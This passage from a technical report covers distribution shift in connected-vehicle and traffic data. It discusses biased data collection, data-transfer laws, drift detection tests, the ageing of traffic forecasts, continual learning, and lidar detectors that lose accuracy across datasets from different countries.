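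A model can look much better than it is when vehicles upload data only in cases where its confidence is low. Suppose a detector misses 100 cyclists per million kilometres, 60 with low confidence and 40 with high confidence that the road is clear. Only the first 60 are uploaded. After the developer retrains the detector on them, misses of that kind fall to 5. The resulting 92% drop in uploads makes the problem appear nearly solved, but total misses have fallen only from 100 to 45, and 40 of those 45 do not trigger an upload.

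Other triggers, such as hard braking or a disagreement between the lidar and the camera, can catch some of these errors. They fail when the driver does not react and both sensors are wrong. Weighting the uploaded clips cannot correct for errors that appear in none of them.

A random sample of clips can include any kind of failure, but it must be large to catch rare ones. If a failure occurs in one clip out of 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 random clips for a 95% chance of including at least one example. At 20 seconds per clip, that is about 167 hours of video, which someone must then review to find the failure.

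Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* that metadata and existing labels can reveal only differences that somebody thought to record. Their method takes images of one kind of object from two places or periods and uses a vision-language model to describe how the two sets differ. For example, it might report that pedestrians wear hats more often in one city than in another. The method can find differences that nobody labelled, but it needs images from both places or periods, so it can't detect anything missing from the images that cars uploaded.

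Once a trigger fires, the car has to send the clip over the network. At nuPlan's data rate, 20 seconds of driving is almost 0.9 gigabytes, which takes about six minutes to send at 20 megabits a second. A car on a remote road may have to wait to send the clip, and may overwrite it if storage fills up, so poor coverage probably reduces the amount of rural data collected.

Compression is one way to send more readings. Havers-Zulka tested a method that replaces a run of sensor readings with a straight line, as long as no reading lies further from the line than a set maximum error. This greatly reduces the amount of data with a modest loss of accuracy, but any jolt smaller than the maximum error can disappear. Losing those jolts might matter for a detector of shallow potholes, though it would not matter much for a map of average speeds.

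Privacy measures remove more detail. Wilson and colleagues blurred all faces and number plates. A model trained on such images cannot learn to tell from a pedestrian's eyes whether the person has seen the car. Blurring also introduces a small covariate shift, because the faces the model processes on the road are not blurred.

Developers then select data on their servers. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a dataset of 4,021 rare and difficult scenes. In a case study that began with 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the original distance. The rules look for things like cyclists, roadworks and debris, using labels that Waymo's own models had already made. They cannot find an object that those models missed, although staff also added some scenes by hand. The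 true share of difficult driving could therefore be higher than the 0.03% that passed this filter.

Finally, annotators label the remaining data, and the rules in the table above differ enough to change which objects are labelled. If the cyclist with the ladder is on a path more than five metres from the mapped drivable area, Argoverse 2 does not label the cyclist. Waymo's perception data would include a label for the cyclist if they were within lidar range, but none of its four classes covers the ladder.

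Labelling can also alter the events it records. Waymo's motion dataset contains road users' tracks and is a standard resource for predicting their movements. Waymo estimated each object's position from both earlier and later frames, which smooths the tracks. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the dataset with robotaxis they had filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in 2023. When cars pulled away from traffic lights, followed other cars and changed lanes, the behaviour in Phoenix fell outside the range in Waymo's data, which had too few short gaps between vehicles and too little abrupt braking.

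Smoothing is a plausible cause, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have isolated its effect. Waymo's scenes date from before 2021 and come from several cities, so the robotaxis' software and the roads differed too. The dataset is poorly suited to predicting sudden braking today, whichever explanation is right.

### Why vehicles differ as sources

Two cars on the same street can produce very different data if their sensors differ. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel et al., 2026) introduces KITScenes, a dataset recorded in Karlsruhe and two other German cities. Its seven lidars return about 906,000 points per frame, compared with about 120,000 for the single lidar used for KITTI, also in Karlsruhe, and about 35,000 for nuScenes. Lidar range also varies, from about 100 metres in nuScenes to about 400 in KITScenes. A distant pedestrian who appears as a clear shape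 in one dataset might be a couple of points in another, or missing.

Equipment also varies with model year. Havers-Zulka puts the number of sensors in a vehicle at around 20 in the early 2000s and more than 100 by 2020. The available sensor data can differ even within a single collection. NVIDIA provides camera and lidar data for all of its 310,895 clips but radar for only 163,850, so a model that learns to rely on radar lacks that input in the other 47%.

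The type of vehicle affects where the sensors are mounted and which roads they record. *TruckDrive* (2026) covers heavy trucks in eight US states, where a camera on the cab looks down on traffic that a car's camera would record from the side or behind. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) found no large public dataset from city buses, although buses operate among pedestrians and cyclists all day.

Vehicle software affects the data because it may be doing the driving. *PAVE* (2025) collects over 140 hours from production cars by Tesla, NIO, AITO, Avatr and XPeng, and the cars drove themselves for more than 100 of those hours. A model trained to drive on these recordings copies the behaviour of five different systems. Karnchanachari and colleagues used only human drivers for nuPlan to avoid teaching a model undesirable automated behaviour. In a customer fleet, a software update could change both how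 the cars drive and which clips their triggers save, so the developer's data would shift suddenly even if nothing on the roads had changed.

Owners are another source of bias, because they decide whether to buy a connected car and often whether to share its data. Suppose 10% of owners in a fleet drive mainly at night. If 30% of them agree to share their data, compared with 60% of everyone else, they make up about 5% of the cars that send data. Doubling the fleet would not change this share. The developer can correct for it by giving each night driver about twice the weight, but must know how many of the owners who refused drive mainly at night.

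### Laws that keep data apart

China has the most direct controls on transferring vehicle data. Its provisions on automotive data security, in force since October 2021, require companies to store "important data" inside the country and to pass a government security assessment before sending any abroad. This includes video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates, and personal information about more than 100,000 people. Since 2022 the Ministry of Natural Resources has also classed the collection of coordinates, images and lidar scans by connected cars as surveying, which foreign-owned companies must leave to a licensed surveyor.

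The European Union restricts the export of personal data and gives users more control over the data their vehicles produce. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company may send personal data outside the European Economic Area only if the destination offers adequate protection or the company has put safeguards in place, with narrow exceptions. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, entitles users of connected products to the data those products generate and lets them share the data with another company. That company may not use the data to develop a competing product, and the maker needs a contract with the user before it can use the non-personal data. Makers must also design products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can easily access the data.

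From model year 2027, US connected-vehicle rules prohibit manufacturers from knowingly importing or selling connected cars with communication or automated-driving software from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The ban extends to communication hardware from model year 2030. A separate Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, bars or restricts deals that would give companies from China, Russia and some other countries access to precise location data from more than 1,000 US devices, even if the data are anonymous.

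These rules regulate security, privacy and competition, so their effect on models has to be inferred. A carmaker that sells in both China and Europe will probably have to keep two training sets, and perhaps train two models. The US rules should keep Chinese makes almost entirely out of American fleet data. The Data Act could help independent developers, but they would receive data only from users who ask for a transfer, which is another form of selection by consent.

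The separation between Chinese and Western data is incomplete, and it may favour Chinese developers. PAVE includes cities in both China and the United States. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that Xiaomi trained its model on nuScenes, nuPlan and NVIDIA's dataset as well as recordings from its own fleet, so a Chinese developer can train on data from Boston's streets. Western developers also have some public Chinese data, such as the roughly 100 hours of dashcam video in D²-City, but that dataset dates from 2019, before China's provisions took effect.

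Private licence terms can also restrict how data are used. NVIDIA's licence permits use only for developing driving systems with NVIDIA technology and classifies benchmark results as confidential. A researcher who found that models trained on the data fail in a particular country might therefore not be free to publish that result.

### More variety or better selection

Training data need to come from varied places because more driving in one place cannot capture what occurs only in another. Wilson and colleagues note that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in wintertime Detroit. Giving Detroit's few mopeds more weight in training would not add new examples. Schwarzkopf and colleagues make a similar argument about streets. They consider Europe's irregular city layouts harder to interpret than those in North America and Asia, where most datasets with detailed maps are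 collected. Detectors lose accuracy when used across such borders, which supports their argument.

Adding countries does not by itself produce a balanced sample. Alam and colleagues provide weights that even out the contributions of places in CROWD. But 52% of the localities have only one video segment, so if localities were weighted equally, a single drive, perhaps on one sunny afternoon, would represent a whole town.

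Wilson and colleagues also argue for selection, because most driving is uneventful and a bigger dataset isn't always better. They kept their sensor data to about the size of earlier datasets so that universities could handle it. Waymo's figures support the idea that selection saves labelling work. At a rate of 0.03%, a developer who labelled logs at random would go through about 3,000 miles to find one mile of the kind that Xu and colleagues kept.

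But a selected dataset misstates how often things happen, which matters when a developer uses it to compare models. Consider a test set in which half of the clips are difficult, while on the road only 0.03% are:

| | Error on difficult clips | Error on ordinary clips | Error on the test set | Error on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 0.10% |
| New model | 5% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 0.20% |

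The new model makes about half as many errors on the test set but twice as many on the road. It could still be safer if errors in difficult scenes are much more likely to injure someone, but the developer cannot tell from the test score alone. The developer also needs a random sample of ordinary driving from the region where the cars will operate. CROWD comes closer to this than the hand-picked datasets because Alam and colleagues looked for routine driving and excluded crashes and near misses, but it includes only driving that people chose to film and upload.

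## Field measurements of how vehicle data change along a route and over time

Developers choosing a training window need to know how fast conditions change on real roads. A car's data can change within minutes as the car moves from a suburb to a highway, or over years as a city's traffic grows. Researchers have measured both kinds of change, but the longest records come from fixed road detectors, not cars.

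### A week of driving on a private mobile network

A car that downloads detailed maps or takes commands from a remote operator needs a forecast of its data rate. Palaios, Vielhaus and colleagues studied this problem in *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023), as part of the German project AI4Mobile. In one week, four vehicles drove more than 3,000 kilometres near Nuremberg, on the A9 highway, on rural roads and in the suburban town of Feucht. They used a private 4G network of ten cells with no other customers, so the team could control how busy the network was and record data inside the base stations as well as in the cars.

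The models predicted maximum throughput, the data rate a device reaches when it requests as much as the network can deliver while other devices compete for capacity. The researchers excluded periods when the cars stood still, because long runs of near-identical readings could have made the models seem more accurate than they were. This left 18,846 download samples and 19,535 upload samples, taken at one per second.

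Download rates reached about 70 megabits a second (Mbit/s). The most accurate model, which combines several hundred decision trees, had an average error of 6.21 Mbit/s when its only inputs were the modem's basic radio readings, such as signal strength. Adding the cell's current data rates and number of active devices reduced the error to 2.93 Mbit/s, and using every available input reduced it to 2.46 Mbit/s.

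Carmakers rarely have the mobile network operator's data, and without them a change in load can look like concept drift. For example, the same signal strength might give 40 Mbit/s in a quiet cell and 10 Mbit/s in a busy one.

### Testing whether a signal is stationary

Palaios and colleagues checked their radio data with the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, which looks for one particular kind of non-stationarity. In the simplest case, each reading is a multiple φ of the previous one plus noise. If φ is between 0 and 1, the effect of any disturbance fades and the signal returns to its usual level. If φ is exactly 1, which statisticians call a unit root, every disturbance has a permanent effect and the signal wanders. The test works as follows:

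1. Fit the equation x(t) − x(t−1) = (φ − 1) · x(t−1) + noise to the readings. The "augmented" version adds several earlier changes to the right-hand side to account for short-term correlation.
2. Assume that φ is 1, and calculate how likely the data would then be to show at least as strong a pull back to the usual level. This probability is the p-value.
3. If the p-value is below 0.05, reject the unit root and treat the signal as stationary.

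The team applied the test to the first t readings of each drive, for every t. The p-value usually fell below 0.05 within 15 minutes, but not when a car stood idle for a while before driving off. To reduce this problem, the researchers planned drives of 40 to 60 minutes.

Passing this test doesn't guarantee that a signal's distribution stays constant. A signal whose variance doubles halfway through a drive can pass because it has no unit root. Even if the data are stationary for an hour on the highway, that is no evidence that the data in Feucht have the same distribution.

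### Drift alarms between suburb and highway

To find changes as they happen, the team used the Page–Hinkley test, which accumulates small deviations until they add up to an alarm. It has two settings, a tolerance δ for ordinary noise and an alarm threshold λ. For a series of readings:

1. Calculate the average of the series.
2. Go through the readings in order and keep a running total, adding each reading minus the average minus δ.
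3. Note the lowest value that the total reaches.
4. Raise an alarm if the final total is more than λ above that lowest value.

Suppose a signal stays at 10 for six readings and then jumps to 20, with δ = 2 and λ = 10. After one reading at 20, the average is 11.4 and the total is 6.6 above its minimum, so there is no alarm. After the second, the average is 12.5 and the total is 11 above its minimum, which triggers an alarm. The test therefore does not respond to a single odd reading but responds quickly to a lasting rise. Detecting a fall, such as a loss of signal strength, requires a mirror-image version of the test.

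Palaios and colleagues set δ to twice the standard deviation of the suburban training data and ran the test on recordings from one vehicle. The test raised 56 alarms on the highway and 17 in the suburb. More alarms were expected on the highway, but the paper does not give alarms per kilometre or per minute. If the car spent 3.3 times as long on the highway, the number of alarms per minute would be the same in both places. The test also often goes off in the suburb, the kind of place the model was trained for.

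The prediction error is stronger evidence. A model trained on suburban data had an average error of 9.68 Mbit/s for highway downloads and an R² of 0.05, meaning it explained only 5% of the variation and did barely better than always predicting the average. The researchers call this concept drift, but they use the term for any change in distribution. The highway data may have contained inputs that never appeared in the suburban data, which would be covariate shift.

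### Four ways to split the same drives

Palaios and colleagues also trained the model on data from all the environments together and tested it with four different divisions of the data. The download results were:

| Division | Test set | Average error (Mbit/s) | Average percentage error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30% of individual readings | 1.58 | 18% | 0.97 |
| Folds | 30% of the data, in blocks of a tenth of a drive | 2.46 | 29% | 0.93 |
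| Time | Second half of every drive | 3.66 | 57% | 0.86 |
| Drive | About 30% of the data, in whole drives | 4.50 | 24% | 0.88 |

The error is 2.3 times as high when the data are split by time as when they are split at random, and 2.8 times as high when they are split by whole drives. The random split gives a lower error because neighbouring samples are dependent, as Musgrove and colleagues found in driver identification. If 70% of readings are randomly assigned to training, about 91% of test readings have at least one neighbour in the training set, recorded a second earlier or later.

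Splitting the data by time leaves less for training, but this probably explains little of the difference. The researchers found that the error levelled off at about 5,000 training samples, and half of the download data is more than 9,000 samples. On the highway, the second half of a drive was the return journey, so the model was tested on the same road in the opposite direction and in different traffic.

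The hardest of the stricter tests depends on the error measure. Testing on whole drives gives the largest error in Mbit/s but a smaller percentage error than testing on folds, perhaps because the drives in the test set had higher data rates.

The researchers prefer folds, which they consider varied enough for a fair test without most of the problems of random division. But a tenth of a drive lasts only four to six minutes, and the model has usually trained on the minutes just before or after. Folds therefore seem a good test of filling gaps in a known drive. Holding out whole drives is closer to the task of predicting data from a car on another day, although with few drives the result depends heavily on which ones are in the test set.

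The same choice arises in space. *Reconstructing hourly traffic on every street of a capital* (2026) describes a model that uses traffic counters on some Paris streets to estimate traffic on the others. When the researchers hid scattered counters, the average error was 297 vehicles an hour and R² was 0.89. When they hid every counter in a district, the error rose to 355 and R² fell to 0.74, and to below 0.4 in the two central districts. They report both results because most Paris streets without a counter have one nearby, whereas a city with few counters would depend on estimates made without nearby counters. They also kept counters that share a data series in the same set, since otherwise the training set could contain an exact copy of a test counter's data.

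### How traffic forecasts age

A week of driving cannot show how a model ages. California's road detectors have recorded traffic every five minutes for more than two decades, and Yin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic*, used them to compare ways of maintaining a model that forecasts the next hour. In one district, the average errors over 2002–2025, in vehicles per five minutes at each detector, were:

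- 42.1 for a model trained in 2002 and never updated
- 27.7 for a rule that repeats the last reading
- 22.1 for a model retrained from scratch every year
- 21.4 for a model that starts from the previous year's version and trains further on the new year's data

An outdated model can therefore be worse than no model, but the first figure probably overstates the effect of age. Only 16% of the possible test values for 2002 were valid, so the original model may have learned from poor data. The network also grew from 1,266 detectors to 4,110.

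Yin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoST*, compared models trained five years earlier with models trained in the test year, using data from six districts in 2020 and 2025. The older models' error was 47.9% higher. When both sets of models included a small correction for each detector, continually updated from recent errors, the gap shrank to 17.7%.

The gap was 18.3% for five-year-old models, 21.7% for ten-year-old models and 21.2% for fifteen-year-old models. These figures come from different test years, so they do not form an exact ageing curve, but they suggest that most of the loss occurs in the first five years.

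Most of what went out of date was specific to individual detectors. These models learn a set of numbers for each detector, which describes how traffic behaves there, and a set of shared weights for traffic in general. Updating only the detector-specific numbers on about a week of recent data cut the 17.7% gap to 2.5%, while updating only the shared weights cut it to 7.8%. The type of model matters too. In a slightly larger comparison, the same kind of model lost 18.0% over five years, while two other designs lost 4.5% and 9.1%.

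*Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years* (2024) found that forecasters using a graph of relations between detectors became less accurate when tested in a later year, while a network using only each detector's own history kept its accuracy. The researchers suspect the cause was a change in the relations between places.

Ageing can also be negligible, at least for a while. The Paris model was frozen and scored every month from January to August 2026. Its error was slightly above the range for the same months of 2022 to 2025 in January and February, and within that range from March to August. However, the model receives live counts from streets across the city, so its inputs already reflect any general rise or fall in traffic, and eight months is short compared with five years.

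Models of internet traffic can go out of date much faster. In *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (2026), the median error of a model without updates rose from 25.5% to 123.9%, or about 11 percentage points a quarter, while a retrained model's error stayed near 29.5%. Road traffic has physical limits that internet use lacks, so this rate can't be used to predict how quickly road traffic models go out of date. It may be more relevant to the load on a connected car's mobile network.

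### Seasonal cycles and lasting change

Many changes in traffic reverse by themselves. Suppose a road carries 1,000 vehicles an hour in January, 1,200 in July and 1,030 the next January. Traffic grew 3% over the year, but extending the trend from the first six months would give a prediction of 1,400 for the second January. CESNET-TimeSeries26 points out that a record shorter than a year cannot separate growth from the rising part of a seasonal cycle.

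The two long studies above avoid this confusion by comparing data from the same time of year in different years. The California comparisons use only January, which leaves the other eleven months untested. The Paris comparison matches each month with the same month in earlier years, so it can test for ageing in both winter and summer.

Shorter cycles are easier to learn. *Low-Rank Cyclostationarity Predictive Routing Is Almost as Good as Real-Time Data-based Routing* (2026) uses a year of travel times from 5,000 road segments in Seoul. Its model assumes that traffic statistics repeat in a regular cycle, and it forecasts from the preceding week's data. On long trips, its routes took an average of 1.23 minutes longer than the best possible route. Its worst-case performance was close to that of a system with data only ten minutes old. Much of the constant change in Seoul's traffic is therefore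 predictable a week ahead. However, the model estimates its spatial patterns only once, and the researchers warn that urban development could make them obsolete.

A deployed system may need to handle both short-term and long-term changes. *DSETA* (Lyu, 2026) describes an arrival-time model that the ride-hailing company DiDi uses in production. One stage learns from the current day's data to account for accidents and holidays. Another learns from a longer period to account for seasons and changes in the road network. Separating the stages should keep the model from learning one afternoon's jam as a permanent feature of the road.

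### Software updates and new trucks

*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a software update on a testbed at the University of Stuttgart, in which four small driverless vehicles use an automated parking service. Seven programs on a server run the service, and a model monitors their processor and memory use for signs of a fault.

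The model had an F1 score of 0.69 before the update. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults detected, and a perfect score is 1. The team then installed a real update that changed how the service scheduled its work. Processor use by the program that manages parking spaces had been steady, but after the update it often dropped to zero or came close to its maximum. The F1 score fell to 0.52, presumably because some patterns that used to indicate a fault had become normal, which is concept drift in the strict sense.

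Retraining raised the score to 0.65 on data from after the update. This was a favourable test, with one update and perfectly correct labels for faults that the team had injected. Real operators make mistakes, and by default, retraining treats an alarm as false unless an expert confirms it. If a busy operator overlooks a real fault, the model could therefore learn to miss similar faults.

A carmaker at least knows when it will release an update and can test its monitoring models on the new version first. But if cars receive the update at different times, their data will also drift at different times, which makes joint training harder.

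Switching to a different truck can have a similar effect. In *Probabilistic Calibration in a Few-Shot Domain Adaptation Setting*, Adamsson and Röst (2024) predicted the energy use of electric trucks operated by the freight company Einride. They tested models in colder weather, on a new type of route and on trucks from a new manufacturer, with only a few test drives in each setting. The models predict a range of likely values, because a planner who relies on a single estimate may send out a truck with too little charge.

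A linear model trained only on the old data did well when the shift was simple, such as a drop in temperature alone. When several conditions changed together, a linear model trained only on the new test drives did better, if there were enough of them. Adamsson and Röst assume covariate shift, which means that the same conditions always lead to the same energy use. This assumption is plausible for cold weather if temperature is an input, but harder to defend for a new manufacturer, whose truck may use a different amount of energy on the same road with the same load.

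### False alarms, late labels and the timing of retraining

If an operator retrains a model whenever a drift alarm goes off, a false alarm can trigger unnecessary retraining. To limit false alarms, Weiß and colleagues required three tests to detect drift. The Page–Hinkley test checks for a change in the average, a second test compares the whole distribution of each measurement between two periods, and a third checks for unusual combinations of values. All three detected drift ten minutes after the software update. Before the update, one of the tests had come close to a false alarm, with a reading of 0.1475 against a threshold of 0.15.

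Requiring all three tests to agree reduces false alarms but also misses more real changes. If the tests were independent, and each raised a false alarm in 5% of periods and detected 90% of real changes, all three together would raise a false alarm in about 0.01% of periods and detect 73% of real changes. In practice, the tests use the same data and tend to make the same errors, so both effects are smaller.

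Even a correctly detected shift in the inputs may not require any action. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) tested two large general-purpose forecasting models, without further training, on weekends, off-peak hours and unfamiliar detectors. Their error stayed the same or fell in 14 of 18 evaluations. Larger shifts tended to go with smaller losses of accuracy, and in one dataset the mildest shift, to weekends, was one of the few that increased error. Off-peak traffic differs greatly from rush-hour traffic but may be easier to predict. However, a stable error can still be high. On ordinary test data from Los Angeles, one of the models had a higher error than a simple historical average.

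An operator can measure a model's error directly only after the correct outputs arrive. In the EvoST experiments, the system can score a one-hour forecast only after the hour has passed, and it corrects itself every 64 time steps, or about every five hours. An accident that clears within an hour is therefore over before the correction takes effect.

Retraining also needs enough data from the new conditions. The same experiments varied how much recent data the five-year-old models received. The table shows how far their error remained above that of a model trained in the test year, with continuous correction for both:

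| Recent data | Old model | Old model with updated detector numbers |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 hours | 20.8% | 21.4% |
| About 21 hours | 15.3% | 19.8% |
| 3.6 days | 17.5% | 4.6% |
| 7 days | 17.7% | 2.6% |

The update made the forecasts worse when it used less than a day of data, but an update after about half a week removed most of the gap. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) reports a similar problem with server-load forecasts, where retraining immediately after a change captured too little of the new pattern. In that study, retraining after an alarm mostly performed as well as retraining every month, so alarms could save computing time where changes are rare.

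*When to Retrain* (2026) notes that a stale model keeps making predictions until its replacement is ready, a delay that research on drift often ignores. If the operator needs four days to collect new data and one day to train and install the model, predictions stay degraded for five days even if the alarm is immediate. This may be tolerable for a travel-time app, but a model that controls a vehicle may need a fallback, such as a lower speed or a human driver.

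### Forgetting old conditions

A model trained only on recent data can lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It is serious when old conditions return, as snow does each winter. Methods that add new knowledge while preserving the old are called continual learning.

The simplest method is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. The Stuttgart team drew 60% of each batch from data recorded after the software update and 40% from data recorded before it. The F1 score on the old data was 0.69 after retraining, so the model had adapted without forgetting. Replay requires the operator to store old data, which can be expensive for a fleet with many cameras.

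Other methods protect the model's weights instead. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

loss = new loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the earlier training, θᵢ is its current value, and Fᵢ measures how much the model's output depends on it. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Changing a weight with F = 10 adds 100 times as much to the penalty as changing one with F = 0.1 by the same amount, so the model learns new conditions mainly by changing weights that mattered little before. Memory aware synapses (MAS) uses a similar penalty but measures importance differently.

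Chen, Tiu and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning for Adaptable Car-Following in Dynamic Traffic Environments*, tested both methods on a network that controls a car's distance from the vehicle ahead. They trained it on fast traffic, then on medium-speed traffic, then on slow traffic. The squared error in following distance on fast traffic was:

| | After fast traffic | After medium traffic | After slow traffic | Total increase |
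|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 23.0 | 47.8 | 81.4 | 3.5 times |
| EWC | 3.0 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 2.7 times |
| MAS | 10.4 | 11.3 | 23.5 | 2.3 times |

The first row clearly shows forgetting. The other two are weaker evidence for the remedies than they appear. All three versions should perform about equally after the first stage, when there is no earlier knowledge to protect, yet the error with EWC is already only about an eighth of the error without protection, so something else must differ between them. The same objection applies to the safety result, in which the protected models never crashed in simulation and the unprotected one crashed in 4.4% of slow-traffic cases. The protected models also still forgot a good deal in relative terms.

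The California data provide more convincing evidence that it helps to keep what a model learned from earlier data. In all nine districts, Yin and colleagues got errors only a few percent lower by training the previous year's model further than by training a new one from scratch. Wu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *CoMemNet*, also report better accuracy and less total training time than retraining for each period. They keep a second copy of the network that changes more slowly, as a stable reference.

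The choice of data for the update also matters. When Yin and colleagues continued training last year's model on only the newly added detectors, the error on those detectors in the district described above was 17.8, slightly better than the 18.0 from training on all detectors. But the error across the whole network rose from 21.4 to 23.7, so an operator who checked only the new detectors would have chosen the worse update.

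## Detection tests across countries, sensors and cooperating vehicles

An object detector can lose most of its accuracy as soon as a developer moves it to another country or mounts it on a different car, whereas a traffic forecasting model usually goes out of date over months or years. Researchers have mostly measured this sudden loss by training lidar detectors on one public dataset and testing them on another without further training.

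### How researchers score a lidar detector

A lidar scan is a set of points in space, each marking where a laser pulse hit something. A detector uses these points to predict a box around each car, with a centre, length, width, height and heading, and gives each box a confidence score. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the one an annotator drew. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union, the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together.

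For cars, the threshold is typically a strict 0.7 overlap. A box of exactly the right size for a 4.8-metre car fails if it is more than about 85 centimetres too far forward.

Average precision (AP) combines these results into one score. Researchers sort the predicted boxes from most to least confident and work down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real cars found so far). AP is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Suppose a scene has two cars, and the detector's first box is right, its second wrong and its third right. Precision is 100% when the detector has found one car and 67% when it has found both, so AP is about 83%. A box with an overlap of 0.69 counts as a false alarm, and the car inside it counts as missed.

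### Five datasets, each tested on the others

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, ran the first broad comparison of this kind. They converted five datasets to one format: KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo's perception data, the first version of Argoverse (from Miami and Pittsburgh) and a Lyft dataset from Palo Alto. On each they trained two detectors, PointRCNN, which works on individual points, and PIXOR, which first sorts the points into a grid. The table gives PointRCNN's AP for 3D boxes, in per cent, on easy cases, which are unobstructed cars within 30 metres:

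| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| Argoverse | 33.9 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 67.4 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Lyft | 39.4 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

On Waymo's data, the model trained on Waymo scores 85.3% and the one trained on KITTI scores 11.9%. The KITTI model scores 82.5% on KITTI's own data, so it is not weak in general.

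Comparing models within a column is safer than comparing scores along a row. On Lyft, the model trained on nuScenes scores 38%, while a model trained on Lyft scores 87%. The nuScenes model also scores 38% on nuScenes, so comparing along its row would hide that gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that nuScenes is a hard test because its lidar has only 32 beams, and they conclude that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training.

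Researchers also score the boxes from a bird's-eye view, which compares only their footprints on the ground. By that measure the two models score 90.1% and 45.2% on Waymo, a much smaller gap of 45 points. For upright boxes, the 3D overlap can never exceed the footprint overlap, and any error in height lowers it further. The average car is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high in KITTI, compared with 4.80, 2.11 and 1.79 in Waymo. Suppose a detector places its box perfectly on an average Waymo car, but the box is only a third of the way from the KITTI size to the Waymo size. The footprint overlap of 0.74 passes, but the volume overlap of 0.67 fails.

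### Car size as the main cause

Two of the study's tests suggest that the models found the cars but drew inaccurate boxes around them. In the first, Wang and colleagues lowered the overlap threshold on KITTI. Below about 0.4, models trained on the other datasets did roughly as well as the one trained on KITTI. In the second, they replaced the predicted size of every roughly detected car with its true size, but kept the predicted position and heading. This correction raised the KITTI model's score on Waymo from 11.9% to 77.1% and the Waymo model's score from 85.3% to 86.2%, so the gap shrank from 73 points to 9.

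A lidar records only the sides of a car that face it, as Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2025) explain in *CornerPoint3D*. The detector has to estimate how far the car extends out of view, based on the cars in its training data. The best-selling vehicle in the United States at the time was a Ford pickup about 5 metres long, and in Germany it was the Volkswagen Golf, at about 4 metres.

Wang and colleagues corrected for this with a method that needs only the average car size in the new place:

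1. Subtract the average size in the source from the average in the target. From KITTI to Waymo, the difference is 0.91 metres in length, 0.49 in width and 0.26 in height.
2. Add the difference to the box around every car in the source data.
3. Stretch the lidar points inside each box to fit.
4. Train the existing model further on the altered scenes.

These are the results for the KITTI model on easy Waymo cases, with two alternatives for comparison:

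| | Bird's-eye view | 3D |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 45.2% | 11.9% |
| Size difference added to each predicted box | 86.1% | 16.2% |
| Further training on size-corrected scenes | 84.6% | 53.3% |
| Further training on ten labelled Waymo scenes | 87.4% | 70.9% |
| Trained on Waymo | 90.1% | 85.3% |

Size-corrected training closes 88% of the gap in the bird's-eye view and 56% of it in 3D. Adding the size difference directly to the predictions can overshoot, because the model already predicts slightly larger boxes for larger cars. On nuScenes, the correction raised the 3D score from 13.3% to 23.9%, closing less than half of the gap to the 38.1% scored by a model trained on nuScenes.

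The averages came from the target's own labels, which a carmaker entering a new country would not have. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with German and American car sales figures. The results were slightly worse but still much better than without correction. The correction helped less, and sometimes made results worse, when both datasets came from the United States, where car sizes are similar.

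### What kind of shift a larger car causes

Larger cars produce different point clouds, and the correct output for a given point cloud often changes too, so the shift is often more than covariate shift. Suppose a lidar sees only the back of a car, and those points fit either a 4.0-metre hatchback or a 4.8-metre saloon. If 80% of such cars are hatchbacks in the source, the best guess for the length is 4.16 metres. If 80% are saloons in the target, the best guess from the same points is 4.64 metres.

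The cause is closer to label shift, as in the pneumonia example, with car size in place of the class. Long cars have become more common, but a given lidar still records a car of a given size in the same way. Correcting for average size alone probably helps so much because the averages describe the part of the distribution that changed.

Some of the gap comes from differences in labelling rules. Waymo puts trucks and cars in one class, and nuScenes labels some Ford pickups as trucks while Argoverse labels them as cars. In *MDT3D*, Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2023) found that the boxes for cyclists in ONCE, a Chinese dataset, cover only the bicycle and average 1.3 metres in height, while those in KITTI include the rider and average 1.7 metres. A detector can find every cyclist in ONCE and still lose points because its boxes include the rider. Correcting for average box size might hide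 this problem in the score, but the two datasets would still define a cyclist differently.

The sensors differ too. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which dataset a single car's points came from, and it was almost always right. A classifier that used only the car's dimensions did worse. The datasets are therefore easier to tell apart by sensor than by car size, although size seems to cause more of the errors. This mismatch also makes the theoretical upper bound on error loose.

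### Lidar beams and points per car

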